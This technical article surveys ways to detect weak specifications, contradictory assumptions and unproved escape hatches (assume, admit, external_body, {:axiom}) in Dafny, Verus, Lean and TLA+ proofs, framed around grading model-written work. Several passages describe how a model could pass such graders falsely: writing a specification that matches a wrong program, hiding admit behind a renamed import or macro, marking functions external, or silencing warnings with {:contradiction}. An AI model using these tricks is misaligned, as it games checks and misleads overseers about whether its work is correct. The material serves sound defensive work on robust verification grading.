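The rule-based translator translated 6,070 of the 16,459 system-property pairs, and 145 of those (2.4%) were trivial or vacuous. The model judged 2,851 pairs unprovable and kept the other 13,608, of which 1,235 (9.1%) were trivial or vacuous. The model's rate is almost four times as high, but the two translators succeeded on different pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gap the model caused. One possible cause is that the model could repair descriptions, and an assumption added in a repair can make the property trivial.

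Keeping these tasks would have distorted the benchmark. The weakest of the eleven models tested, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the 40 evaluation tasks, but it could have received credit for a trivial one by submitting nothing.

If an empty proof succeeds, the theorem may be vacuous or just easy. The function `octuple`, which multiplies a number by eight, verifies with an empty proof even though its contract fixes the answer exactly. The test is therefore useful only for tasks that should need a proof. It also misses theorems that are vacuous for a reason the solver cannot find on its own. It must have missed the leader-election theorem if that theorem went through the same filter, since the researchers ran proof search only on translations whose empty proof had failed.

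### Replacing the program

If the specification describes a function, a better test is to replace the function's body with something useless. Here is the earlier sorting example in Dafny, without its "same elements" requirement and without any sorting:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
    r := [];
}
```

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, Dafny accepts a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. The standard fix is to add a second postcondition, `multiset(r) == multiset(s)`, which requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Dafny then rejects the function, because its output for `[3]` would be missing the 3.

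Several weaker repairs look just as reasonable on a quick read. For each one, the table shows a wrong answer that it allows for the input `[2, 1, 1]`, which should give `[1, 1, 2]`.

| What the postconditions require | A wrong answer they allow |
|---|---|
| In order | `[]` |
| In order, same length as the input | `[0, 0, 0]` |
| In order, same set of values | `[1, 2]` |
| In order, same length and same set of values | `[1, 2, 2]` |
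| In order, same elements with repeats | none |

A do-nothing body exposes only the weakness in the first row, and a body that fills a list of the right length with zeros exposes the second. To expose the third or fourth, the substitute has to do part of the task, such as sorting the list and then dropping duplicates. A grader should therefore try several substitutes, including one that returns the input unchanged, which passes if the specification doesn't require any order.

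Silva and colleagues tested 491 functions, 431 of which had weak specifications. They replaced each function's body with a do-nothing version that set every output to a default value, such as zero or an empty list. Even this simple test exposed 69% of the weak specifications.

For some of the hardest algorithms in their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues split the specification into clauses and proved in Lean that dropping any one of them would allow unintended behaviour. Every clause is therefore needed, but the specification could still be missing others.

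### Mutating the program

Programmers have long used mutation testing to judge test suites, and it can also check a specification. It makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and verifies each copy, called a mutant, against the original specification. A surviving mutant, one that still verifies, may reveal behaviour that the specification leaves open.

Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

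```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
    ensures m >= a
{
    if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The table lists eight mutants and Dafny's verdict on each under three contracts. The first is the contract above. The second adds `m >= b`, and the third also requires `m` to equal one of the two inputs.

| Change | `m >= a` | and `m >= b` | and equal to an input |
|---|---|---|---|
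| `a >= b` becomes `a > b` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `a >= b` becomes `a < b` | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `a >= b` becomes `true` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `a >= b` becomes `false` | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `m := a` becomes `m := b` | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `m := b` becomes `m := a` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `m := a` becomes `m := a + 1` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
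| `m := b` becomes `m := b + 1` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Survivors | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the verifier rejects. It rises from 3/8 for the first contract to 5/8 for the second and 7/8 for the third. The third contract is perfect, but it cannot score 8/8 because one mutant is equivalent to the original program. That mutant changes `>=` to `>`, which affects which branch runs only when the inputs are equal, and both branches then return the same number.

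Equivalent mutants are the main source of false alarms. Amaral and colleagues applied 40 kinds of change to 794 Dafny programs and produced 118,458 mutants, of which 30,459 survived. Most of the survivors were in functions without a postcondition of their own, which is common and often harmless in Dafny. That left 11,035 in functions with one. The researchers picked 24 files at random and examined all 284 survivors of this kind by hand:

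- 77 revealed a real weakness
- 157 were equivalent to the original program
- 50 allowed no clear conclusion

The 77 came from five weak specifications. One, for a function that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value. The work took one person eight hours, at about 1.7 minutes per mutant, which is practical for a few new functions but not for a training run that grades thousands of submissions.

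Rejected mutants can also be misleading. If a loop invariant written for the original loop no longer fits the altered one, Dafny may reject a mutant that satisfies the specification. The mutation score then wrongly counts the change as caught by the specification. Silva and colleagues found 21 weak specifications that had perfect mutation scores because none of their mutants happened to verify. Replacing the whole body avoids this problem by removing the loop along with its invariants, which probably helps explain why the do-nothing substitute is so effective.

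To remove the false alarms, Silva and colleagues generate inputs that meet the precondition, run the original program and each surviving mutant on them, and report a weakness only if the outputs differ. For the ladder function, the tool replaced the whole body with `result := 0` and found a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1. On this input, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. Anyone can check this by verifying both programs and running them on that input.

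The drawback is that the tool misses some weak specifications, including 268 of the 3,323 in the full dataset. For 107 of those 268, it found no input that met the precondition, and for 96 it tried at least 50 inputs without finding a difference.

A grader can find most weak specifications without trying every kind of mutation. On the same 491 functions, the do-nothing substitute alone found 69% of them with 0.6% of the mutants that a full search generates. Adding a second kind of mutation raised the share found to 85%, with 1.4% of the mutants. A set of twelve kinds found 94%, with 23% of the mutants.

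### Trying wrong outputs on known inputs

If the task comes with test cases, a grader can test the specification without any program. Suppose a test lists `[1, 2, 3]` as the right output for `[3, 1, 2]`. The specification should accept this pair and reject the same input paired with `[1, 2]`, `[3, 1, 2]` or `[1, 2, 4]`. A postcondition that requires only ascending order wrongly accepts `[1, 2]` and `[1, 2, 4]`.

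*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) notes that altering an output can cause a false alarm when an input has several correct outputs. The altered output may also be correct, and the grader then marks the specification as faulty for accepting it. For example, in a search for the value 5 in `[5, 5]`, positions 0 and 1 are both correct.

Test cases also help detect preconditions that are too narrow, which the substitution and mutation tests cannot do. The grader evaluates the precondition on every test input and flags the specification if the precondition excludes a legitimate one. Random inputs are a poor substitute because they often violate reasonable preconditions. When Silva and colleagues drew inputs at random, the median precondition accepted only 12% of them, and the preconditions of hundreds of functions accepted none. Many of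 those preconditions are reasonable. For example, the ladder function requires the rung heights to be positive and strictly increasing, and a random list almost never meets that requirement.

Zhao and colleagues chose expert review over test cases for their benchmark. A specification often makes a claim about infinitely many values, and an executable version may check only a few of them, which can weaken the specification. They also cite the company Harmonic, which reported errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, an earlier Lean benchmark whose creators had validated the specifications with tests.

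A known bug is an especially good test because it is a wrong program that somebody actually wrote. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) builds verified versions of 500 real software issues, each with a known fix. The fixed code must verify against the new specification, and the buggy code must fail. One issue concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, code that produced an enormous box would verify, even though the original buggy code would still fail. *SWE-PROOF* therefore also requires most small mutations of the fixed code to fail, and has models try to write a wrong program that verifies.

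### Proving that only one output is possible

The tests so far search for a wrong program that satisfies the specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses the verifier to try to prove that no such program exists. Ordinary verification first shows that the code's output satisfies the specification. A second step assumes that an arbitrary output satisfies the specification, calls the function, and has Dafny try to prove that the two outputs are equal. If both steps succeed, the code and the specification are equivalent. For `Max` with only the postcondition `m >= a`, the second step fails because 100 satisfies it for the inputs 1 and 2, but `Max` returns 2.

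Silva and colleagues simplify the second step by calling the function twice. For `Sort` the check is:

```
method SortTwice(s: seq<int>) returns (r1: seq<int>, r2: seq<int>)
    ensures r1 == r2
{
    r1 := Sort(s);
    r2 := Sort(s);
}
```

It may look as though this must succeed, because the same code runs twice on the same input. But Dafny uses only a method's contract when it checks a caller, as Verus does. All it has to work with is that both results satisfy the postcondition $Q$, so it has to prove that

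$$Q(x, y_1) \wedge Q(x, y_2) \Rightarrow y_1 = y_2$$

for every allowed input $x$. If `Sort` promises only ascending order, `r1` could be empty and `r2` could be `[7]`, and the proof fails.

If this check succeeds, the two results must be equal for every allowed input, though this is meaningful only if at least one input is allowed. A failure may mean only that the solver could not find the proof. The full contract for `Sort` does force the two results to be equal, but proving this requires induction over the length of the list, which Dafny may not find unaided. Silva and colleagues automatically certified 515 of the 587 strong specifications in their dataset. The other 72 needed extra proof text, with a median of 32 lines. The version by Zeng and colleagues certified 453. It fails, for example, on a correct specification for squaring the elements of an array, because Dafny cannot establish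 that the arbitrary array existed before the call.

A model can supply the missing proofs. Silva and colleagues settled four of the functions their tool had left undecided by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5. The agent settled all of them, at about 27 cents each, either by proving the specification strong or by finding a wrong program that still satisfies it and an input that exposes the error. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a separate program checks that the agent left the original function and contract unchanged and added no assumptions, then runs Dafny again.

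Zeng and colleagues applied their test to three older Dafny benchmarks. In DafnySynthesis, 76% of examples passed, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 43% in DafnyBench. Some examples failed because Dafny could not prove a strong specification equivalent to the code, so the failure rates overstate the number of weak specifications. But among 50 examples written by experts, the test led the researchers to nine with an ambiguous specification or faulty code that an earlier review had missed.

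The equivalence test can pass a program that solves the wrong problem, which matters a good deal when the test serves as a reward. A model asked for a sorting function could write one that returns its input and give it the postcondition `r == s`. The code and the specification would be equivalent, but both would be wrong. Zeng and colleagues saw this kind of behaviour in GPT-5, now an old model. It had the highest equivalence rate on their new problems, at 2.65%, but its passing solutions were often simplified programs that did not do what the problem asked. A known test case would catch the fake sort, so a grader gains a lot by using the two tests together.

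### How often specifications turn out weak

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had models write the specification, code and proof for 154 tasks from a verification competition. A task counts as passed if the verification tool returns no errors, and the only check on whether the specification fits the task is the model's own assessment. The best model passed 9.4% of the tasks after five attempts. Because a weak specification makes a task easier to pass, that figure is an upper limit on the share the model actually solved.

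Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which a model translated from one language to another. They used a second model to catch crude failures, such as a postcondition replaced by `ensures true`, and then inspected by hand five randomly chosen successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications they inspected were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The sample is small, and restricting it to tasks that a model had solved probably favours weak specifications.

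Silva and colleagues found the highest rate when they checked the labels in VeriEquivBench. Of 359 specifications labelled strong in single-function files, 252 (70%) were weak. These specifications were labelled strong because a model wrote them when asked for complete ones, and nobody had assessed them individually. The dataset leaves out every function that Dafny could not verify, and strong specifications are harder to verify, so the share of weak specifications among everything the model wrote may well be lower. Human labels were better but not reliable. Of 218 functions in DafnySynthesis, 51 had weak specifications, and people had labelled 19 of those strong.

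In the most realistic test, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a bug report and the full repository, and asked for a specification and a program that satisfies it. Three auditing models then used the verifier to look for flaws in each specification. An average of 56% of the specifications passed across three verification tools. Only about 4% failed because a buggy program could pass verification, and about 3% because the precondition excluded legitimate inputs.

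The most common failure, at 42%, was that the specification covered too little of the task. Real fixes often involve several functions, and the model specified some of them well and left out the others. Substitution, mutation and equivalence tests only check functions that have a specification, so a grader that relies on them would pass most of these incomplete answers. To catch the omissions, the grader also needs a list of the functions the task requires, taken from a source other than the model's answer.

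## Finding contradictory assumptions and inconsistent axioms

Even a specification that defines a function's output exactly guarantees nothing if the proof depends on assumptions that cannot all be true. Mutation testing sometimes reveals this problem, because every mutant verifies when the precondition is impossible to satisfy. But it does not show which assumptions contradict each other, and the contradiction may come from an axiom or a library contract in another file.

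### Why a contradiction proves everything

If the assumptions include a statement $A$ and its opposite $\neg A$, they prove any goal $G$. Assuming $A$ makes "$A$ or $G$" true, because an "or" needs only one true side. But $\neg A$ rules out the first side, so $G$ must be true. In the version of `below_threshold` that required the limit `t` to be above 100 and below 10, $A$ is `100 < t`, and the other precondition implies $\neg A$. $G$ could be the postcondition or even a false statement such as $0 = 1$.

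A solver reaches the same result by searching for a counterexample. For the goal $G$ and the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$, that means values that satisfy

$$A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \wedge \neg G$$

If no values satisfy the assumptions, then none satisfy the assumptions together with the negation of the goal $G$, whatever $G$ is, so the solver returns the same answer as it would for a proof from consistent assumptions.

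### How contradictions get in

Clashing preconditions, as in `below_threshold`, are the simplest case. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a manual page for a verifier of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), gives an example that is harder to spot. A rule deposits money, transfers it, and asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive. Both calls use the same transaction record, which includes the amount of currency sent with the call. `deposit` fails if that amount is zero and `transfer` fails if it is not, so no execution reaches the assertion. The written requirements are all reasonable, and the contradiction comes from the code they are combined with.

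An axiom that is false for just one argument can make every theorem in a file provable. Suppose a model adds a Lean axiom that $n / n = 1$ for every natural number $n$. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so for $n = 0$ the axiom amounts to $0 = 1$. An axiom audit would list this axiom but not show that it is false. A lemma that calls itself forever can also prove a falsehood if the verifier does not check that it terminates.

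Assumed contracts for library functions, or for functions nobody has written yet, are another common source. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example in Dafny, shown here with shorter names:

```
function {:axiom} Find(s: seq<int>, x: int, lo: int, hi: int): (i: int)
    requires 0 <= lo < |s| && 0 <= hi < |s|
    ensures lo < i < hi
    ensures s[i] == x

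method Caller() {
    var s := [42, 43];
    var i := Find(s, 47, 0, 1);
    assert s[i] == 45;
}
```

`Find` is meant to return the position of `x` somewhere between `lo` and `hi`. It has no body, and the `{:axiom}` attribute makes Dafny assume its contract without proof. The call passes 0 and 1 as `lo` and `hi`, so the first postcondition becomes $0 < i < 1$, which no integer satisfies. Dafny then accepts the assertion that `s[i]` is 45, although the list contains only 42 and 43, and by default it gives no warning.

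The contract works for other calls. In the list `[5, 6, 7]`, with limits 0 and 2, `Find` can return position 1 for the value 6, so a person who tries one sensible example will notice nothing wrong. The false assertion would still verify if the contract allowed the limits themselves, with `lo <= i <= hi`, because the list doesn't contain 47 and the second postcondition still requires `s[i]` to be 47. The contract also needs a precondition that `x` occurs in the range.

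In general, it is safe to assume a contract with precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$ only if some output exists for every allowed input:

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow \exists y.\; Q(x, y)$$

### Trying to prove "false"

The oldest test is to have the verifier try to prove something false. In `Caller`, Dafny rejects `assert false` before the call to `Find` but accepts it after the call, so the call must introduce the contradiction. Engineers call this a smoke test, and several verifiers can insert the assertions automatically. Certora has a variant that ignores the user's assertions and checks whether any execution can reach the end of the rule, which exposes the contradiction in the deposit example.

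*No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard et al., 2024) describes the smoke tests in Frama-C, a verifier for C programs. It warns that overly strong requirements can silently remove large parts of a program from the proof. Smoke tests are a simple idea, but Blanchard and colleagues had to optimise them before they worked on larger programs. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* covers similar warnings for the SPARK language. These warnings are off by default because each one needs a separate prover call.

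A verified `assert false` does not always indicate a mistake. The line may be in a branch that can never run, or in a deliberate proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of its goal and derives something impossible. Such cases can make real mistakes hard to find. Tomb and Joshi got 2,897 warnings when they ran Boogie's smoke tests on one non-public codebase, too many for them to classify. Dafny translates programs into the Boogie language before verifying them, so the warnings referred to the translated code.

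If `assert false` fails, the assumptions may still be contradictory. For example, a function might require positive integers with $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$. No such integers exist, by a case of Fermat's Last Theorem, but a solver will probably run out of time before proving this. No program can decide in general whether a set of statements about integers is contradictory.

Solvers also tend to apply a general fact only to expressions that already appear in the problem. If a file contains `Find` but never calls it, the solver may never apply the fact to neighbouring limits, in which case an `assert false` in that file will fail.

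When a solver works alone, a contradiction it cannot find does little harm. But a language model can write lemmas and intermediate assertions that lead the solver to the contradiction. A grader should therefore also run the smoke test at the end of the model's proof, with all of those lemmas and assertions in place.

### Asking the solver which facts it used

A more informative method is to find out what the solver needed for a proof that succeeded. In `Caller`, the solver has these facts, the last of which is the opposite of the goal:

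1. `0 < i`
2. `i < 1`
3. `s[i] == 47`
4. `s[i] != 45`

Many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the facts that cannot all be true together. Here the first two facts are enough to form one. Since the core does not contain the negated goal, the same proof would work for any goal, and the assertion is vacuous. Tomb and Joshi call this method static coverage, by analogy with the coverage of a test suite. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny reports both the assertion in `Caller` and its own check that `i` is a valid position as "proved using contradictory assumptions". Unsatisfiable cores also help identify preconditions that no proof used and code that no specification constrains.

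A core may contain more facts than it needs. Facts 1, 2 and 4 also form a core, and if the solver returns that one, the goal seems to have mattered, so Dafny gives no warning. The post that announced the feature acknowledges this weakness (Dafny, 2023).

The method can miss a contradiction even with the smallest possible core. Suppose the assertion in `Caller` were `s[i] == 47`. The contract of `Find` provides this fact, so the solver can prove the assertion without using the contradiction. If an assertion produces no warning, that means only that its proof did not need a contradiction, and the proof of the next assertion still might.

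Tomb and Joshi measured the overhead on four Dafny codebases with 22,792 proof goals. Total solving time rose by 20% to 73%, mostly because of a few very hard goals, while the time for the median goal changed by between −4% and 6%. The number of goals that failed to verify rose from 6 to 28, because the extra bookkeeping can make a difficult proof exceed the limit. A grader should verify the submission normally first and look for contradictions in a second run, or it will reject some valid proofs.

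The analysis produced 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned assumptions or assertions that were not needed for any proof. The others included 17 plain `assume false` statements and 31 deliberate proofs by contradiction. Another 69 came from a contradiction in the axioms about newly created objects that Dafny itself adds to programs, so users could not have found the cause by searching only their own code. The Dafny team has since fixed the contradiction.

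On one codebase, Boogie's smoke tests gave 2,897 warnings, while static coverage gave 78 and used less solver time. The comparison covers only that codebase because the smoke tests failed on many of the other programs.

When a proof by contradiction is deliberate, programmers can silence the warning by putting the attribute `{:contradiction}` on the assertion. A model can do the same for a proof that should not pass, so a grader needs to look for new uses of the attribute.

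### Following assumptions across a program

Contradictions are also part of normal verification. *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (Brugger, Keusch et al., 2026) gives the example of a method that takes two Boolean inputs, `x` and `y`, and assumes they are equal. The method sets `a` to 1 or −1 depending on `x` and `b` to 1 or −1 depending on `y`, then asserts that `a * b` is positive.

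This method has four paths. On two of them, `x` and `y` differ, which contradicts the assumption, so a verifier that checks each path separately drops them. On the other two, the assigned values make the product positive, so the solver never uses the assumption. A simple record of the facts used would therefore omit the assumption, even though the assertion is false without it, because $1 \times -1 = -1$.

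Brugger and colleagues solve this by recording why the verifier dropped each path and linking those reasons to every later check on that path. They also link methods to each other, so the tool can show that a caller's proof depends on an `assume` in a method it calls. For `Find`, this would show which other proofs in a project depend on the impossible contract. Their tool works for Viper, a general verification language, and for Gobra, a Go verifier built on Viper.

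The researchers identified by hand the true dependencies of 127 properties in 18 small programs, and the tool missed none of them. On average, about 84% of the dependencies it reported in Viper and 81% in Gobra were real. An auditor would have to dismiss some false leads, but when judging a model's work, that is better than missing an assumption. The test programs did not include concurrent code, and the developers had not yet tuned the Gobra version.

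### Replacing the goal in a Lean proof

Lean's kernel does not use a solver, so there is no unsat core to inspect. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) replace the goal of a finished proof with a meaningless proposition and recompile the proof. If it still compiles, the proof never used the goal, and the most likely reason is that the theorem's hypotheses contradict each other.

They developed the check after a model translated a formula from a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean. The formula approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral $C(z)$ in the quarter of the complex plane where both coordinates are positive. The Lean theorem assumes a list of all these zeros with strictly increasing real parts, but the reference work orders them by absolute value.

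The change makes the hypotheses impossible to satisfy, though it looks harmless. Far along the list, the imaginary parts of the zeros approach 0. By symmetry, if $x + iy$ is a zero of the function, so is $y + ix$, so some zeros have arbitrarily small real parts. The list has to include all of these, but any with a smaller real part than the first zero on the list cannot come after it.

The proof compiled, and all the language-model judges that Mei and Douglas compared accepted the statement as a faithful translation. Only the vacuity check detected the problem. The obvious repair, requiring the absolute values to increase strictly, would leave the hypotheses contradictory because $x + iy$ and $y + ix$ are equally far from the origin.

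The check needs a finished proof, and its result depends on how that proof is written. A proof of "$P$ and $Q$" can split the goal into two parts and derive each from the same contradiction. The splitting step fails on a meaningless goal, so the altered proof does not compile and the check misses the contradiction. A model-written proof could get past the check this way by accident.

False alarms are common too. On 617 statements from Lean research projects, the vacuity check, which also flags statements that Lean can prove with trivial methods, raised 12 alarms, and 8 were false. An alarm is therefore a good reason for a person to look at a theorem, but not to reject it automatically.

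### Showing that the assumptions can hold

Ruling out a contradiction requires an example that meets all the assumptions at once. For a precondition, one set of arguments is enough. A grader can write a small caller that passes typical arguments and check that the caller verifies.

An assumed library contract must have a valid output for every allowed input, so checking one example is not enough, as `Find` shows. The usual check is to write a body for the function and verify it. The body can be slow, because it only has to show that the contract can be satisfied. Dafny would reject any body for `Find`, since no integer lies strictly between 0 and 1.

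If several assumptions concern the same object, the example has to satisfy all of them at once, because assumptions that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. This applies to the hypotheses of a Lean theorem and to a group of axioms about one data type.

An example that satisfies the assumptions shows that they are consistent, but they may still be wrong for the system in question. A contract that requires a random-number generator to return 4 every time would pass this test because it is easy to implement, but the contract does not describe the generator in a real library.

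### Vero's specification audit

A model can also prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to satisfy it. Ye and colleagues collected such proofs while building Vero and checked each one by hand against the original project. They confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, plus six groups of specifications that could not all hold at once. They repaired all of them before testing the models.

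| Defect | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Mistranslated definition or meaning | 18 |
| Missing condition on the inputs or operation | 17 |
| Mismatch with the reference code | 2 |
| Direct conflict between specifications | 1 |

The direct conflict was in a repository that processes security certificates. Two specifications describe a function that converts one character of Base64, a way to write binary data as text, to bits. The first requires the function to accept `=`, which pads the end of a Base64 text and carries no bits. The second requires it to reject every character whose code lies between those of `9` (57) and `A` (65), which includes `=` (61). Reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 found it and proved that no function can meet both requirements. Ye and colleagues repaired the second specification by exempting `=`.

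In Vero these two specifications are goals, so the conflict made the task impossible to complete honestly. If a project instead assumed both specifications for a Base64 library that it had not verified, every theorem in the project would become provable.

Three other specifications concerned lists of keys and allowed any comparison function. One required a strictly ordered list to contain no duplicates. GPT-5.5 refuted it with a comparison that gives the same answer for every pair of keys. If that answer is always "less than", for example, a list with the same key twice counts as strictly ordered. Ye and colleagues added assumptions that the comparison behaves sensibly, but such assumptions can introduce a contradiction if they are too strong.

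A repaired specification can still be wrong. Seven specifications about bitmasks, which are lists of on-off flags, failed for masks of unequal or extreme length. The first repair of four of them was still false for masks longer than $2^{64}$, and a second model rejected it. After the final repair, Ye and colleagues proved that all seven hold for the reference code. Such a proof is better evidence of a correct repair than checking that the old counterexample no longer works.

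Two models did the auditing. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 30, with 25 in common, so Codex added five that Opus 4.8 had missed. Both may have missed others, since the audit only finds a defect if a model manages to prove it.

### A protocol that could not start

The leader-election theorem from *TLA-Verus*, that no two computers lead in the same term, was vacuous because the model of the system contained a contradiction. The protocol is a variant of Raft, a widely used method for keeping a group of computers in agreement.

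The proving model's first output was a refusal, with the claim that the property was false and a description of ten steps by which two of three computers, `a` and `b`, both become leader in term 1. The output attributed this to a rule that lets a computer forget its vote and vote again in the same term, which real Raft does not allow.

Strelbytska and colleagues had told the reviewing model to be sceptical of such claims. It retraced the ten steps and found that the first was impossible. To start an election, `a` has to send a message to each of the other two computers. The specification describes sending as an equation for the new collection of messages, and with two recipients there are two equations:

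$$messages' = messages \cup \{\text{message to } b\}$$
$$messages' = messages \cup \{\text{message to } c\}$$

Both have to hold at once, but their right-hand sides differ. In a group of three or more computers, none can take this step, so the protocol never leaves its initial state.

With two computers there is only one message to send, so the first step works, but a later step fails. To become a candidate, a computer has to add one message and remove another, and the specification again gives two incompatible equations for the result. The proving model then needed only one more round to prove that any candidate or leader must be the only computer in its group, which implies the property.

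A smoke test on the whole specification would have missed this contradiction. TLA+ allows steps that change nothing, so the computers can sit idle forever and the specification as a whole is consistent. The contradiction appears only if the tester assumes that a particular step occurs, such as a computer becoming a candidate, and tries to prove "false" from that. Testing every kind of step this way would also show which parts of the protocol can never run.

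The voting rule that the first model flagged does depart from Raft. Correcting only the message equations might allow two leaders in one term, which would make the theorem false instead of vacuous. The published specification also includes the property that some computer eventually becomes leader, which is false in every group of three or more. Trying to prove this property would have exposed the fault without a second model.

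## Searching Dafny, Verus and similar code for unproved assumptions

The contradiction in the leader-election protocol was hard to find because every line of the specification was ordinary TLA+. Unproved assumptions in Dafny and Verus are usually easier to find, because the author has to write a particular keyword or attribute to introduce one. A grader can search for these keywords and attributes, but it needs a complete list, and a few kinds of assumption can be introduced without a keyword.

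### What each construct does

The simplest escape hatch is `assume`. Weakest preconditions show how it differs from `assert`, which asks the solver to prove a fact. If $Q$ must be true afterwards, then

$$wp(\texttt{assert}\ P,\ Q) = P \wedge Q$$
$$wp(\texttt{assume}\ P,\ Q) = P \Rightarrow Q$$

With `assert`, the solver has to prove $P$ as well as $Q$, while with `assume` it has to prove $Q$ only for the cases in which $P$ holds. If $P$ is `false`, there are no such cases, so nothing is left to prove. Verus's `admit()` has the same effect as `assume(false)`.

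An author can also move the assumption into a lemma. This one could replace the `assume` in `below_threshold`:

```
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn all_below(l: &[i32], t: i32)
    ensures
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
}
```

The `external_body` attribute makes Verus accept the lemma's conclusion without checking its empty body. `below_threshold` can then call the lemma after its loop, and no `assume` appears anywhere. The lemma is more dangerous than the `assume`. Every element is in fact below the limit when the loop ends, but the lemma has no precondition, so its conclusion applies to every list and every limit. Calling it on a non-empty list with the first element as the limit yields that this element is smaller than itself, and anything can be proved from that contradiction.

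The table lists the main escape hatches in the two languages. Both also have ways to waive the check that code terminates.

| Construct | Effect | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Verus: `assume(P)` | Accepts `P` from that line on | Finding out which fact a proof lacks |
| Verus: `admit()` | Accepts all that remains to be proved on the path | Standing in for an unwritten proof |
| Verus: `axiom fn`, or `external_body` on a lemma | Accepts the lemma's conclusion | Stating a trusted fact about mathematics or hardware |
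| Verus: `external_body` on executable code | Accepts the contract and ignores the body | Wrapping a call to unverified code |
| Verus: `assume_specification` | Gives an unproved contract to a function defined elsewhere | Using a library |
| Verus: `external` | Hides an item from Verus entirely | Leaving out code that no verified function uses |
| Dafny: `assume P` | Accepts `P` from that line on | Finding out which fact a proof lacks |
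| Dafny: lemma, function or method without a body | Accepts its postconditions | Stating an axiom, or planning code top-down |
| Dafny: `{:axiom}` | Marks a missing proof as deliberate | Acknowledging a trusted fact |
| Dafny: `{:extern}` | Accepts the contract of code in another language | Calling C# or Java libraries |
| Dafny: `{:verify false}` | Skips all checks of one declaration | Saving time during development |

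Verus reports an error if verified code refers to an `external` item, so the attribute cannot supply a false fact to a proof. But a model can mark a difficult function `external` if no verified code calls it, and Verus will report no errors because it skips the function. Moving the function out of the `verus!` block that encloses verified code has the same effect. A grader should therefore check which functions Verus verified, as well as the number of errors.

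In Dafny, an author can introduce an assumption by leaving something out:

```
lemma AllBelow(l: seq<int>, t: int)
    ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |l| ==> l[i] < t
```

Dafny accepts this false lemma because it has no body. If the author adds an empty pair of braces, Dafny tries to prove the lemma and rejects it. Similarly, if a loop has no body, Dafny assumes its invariants when it verifies the code that follows. Recent versions of Dafny warn about a missing lemma body, but a model can silence the warning by adding `{:axiom}`.

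Other verifiers have similar features. F*, which researchers often use for verified cryptography, has `assume` and `admit`, and an option set inside a file can make it skip the checks it would normally give to the solver. Frama-C accepts axioms, facts marked `admit`, and the contracts of C functions whose bodies it does not have, all without proof. In SPARK, a programmer can write `pragma Assume` or exclude a body from analysis. AdaCore also describes how SPARK users can suppress or justify the prover's messages, which is necessary because some are false alarms. Such a justification is a person's argument that no tool checks.

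### Why a text search is not enough

Searching the submission for `assume(`, `admit(` and the other markers catches careless cases but misses markers with small changes in formatting. Rust allows a space or a comment between a function's name and its bracket, so a search for `assume(` won't find `assume (false)`.

Strelbytska and colleagues publish a table of the patterns that their checks on Verus proofs reject. It covers `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` and `axiom`, and two of its examples hide the marker. The first renames `admit` when importing it, and the second wraps an `assume` in a macro, a piece of code that expands into other code before compilation:

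```
use vstd::pervasive::admit as shh;

macro_rules! m { () => { assume(false) } }
proof { m!(); }
```

After the first line, a proof can call `shh()`, and a search for `admit(` finds nothing. In the second example, the marker is still in the file but outside the proof, so a tool that inspects only the proof block finds a call to something named `m`.

A text search also raises false alarms, because it flags comments such as "we never use assume(false) here" and messages that contain the same words. Deleting comments before searching can hide real assumptions. If one text string contains `/*` and a later one contains `*/`, a simple script will treat everything between them as a comment and delete it, including any `assume`.

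Parsing the code solves most of these problems, because a parser ignores spacing and distinguishes calls from comments and strings. The grader can also use it to flag any import of `admit`, even under another name. Macros are an exception because a Rust parser leaves their contents as an uninterpreted sequence of words and symbols. The grader therefore has to expand macros before checking the code, search their definitions separately, or forbid new ones.

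The search also has to cover the whole project, because an `assume_specification` can be in a different module, or even a different package, from the function it describes. Verus can apply certain lemmas automatically once a file imports them, so a false axiom may affect a proof that never mentions it.

### Rejecting only what is new

A grader cannot reject every file that contains a marker, because the task itself may contain some. Strelbytska and colleagues reject a marker only if it is net-new, meaning it appears in the submission but not in the original task. They ignore comments in this comparison.

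They added this rule to lynette, which on its own checks only that the contracts, logical definitions and executable code are unchanged. Lynette allows new lemmas, and it deliberately allows any change inside a proof because the model needs freedom there. It would therefore accept a proof consisting only of `admit()`, or a new `axiom fn` that concludes `false`, but the net-new rule catches both.

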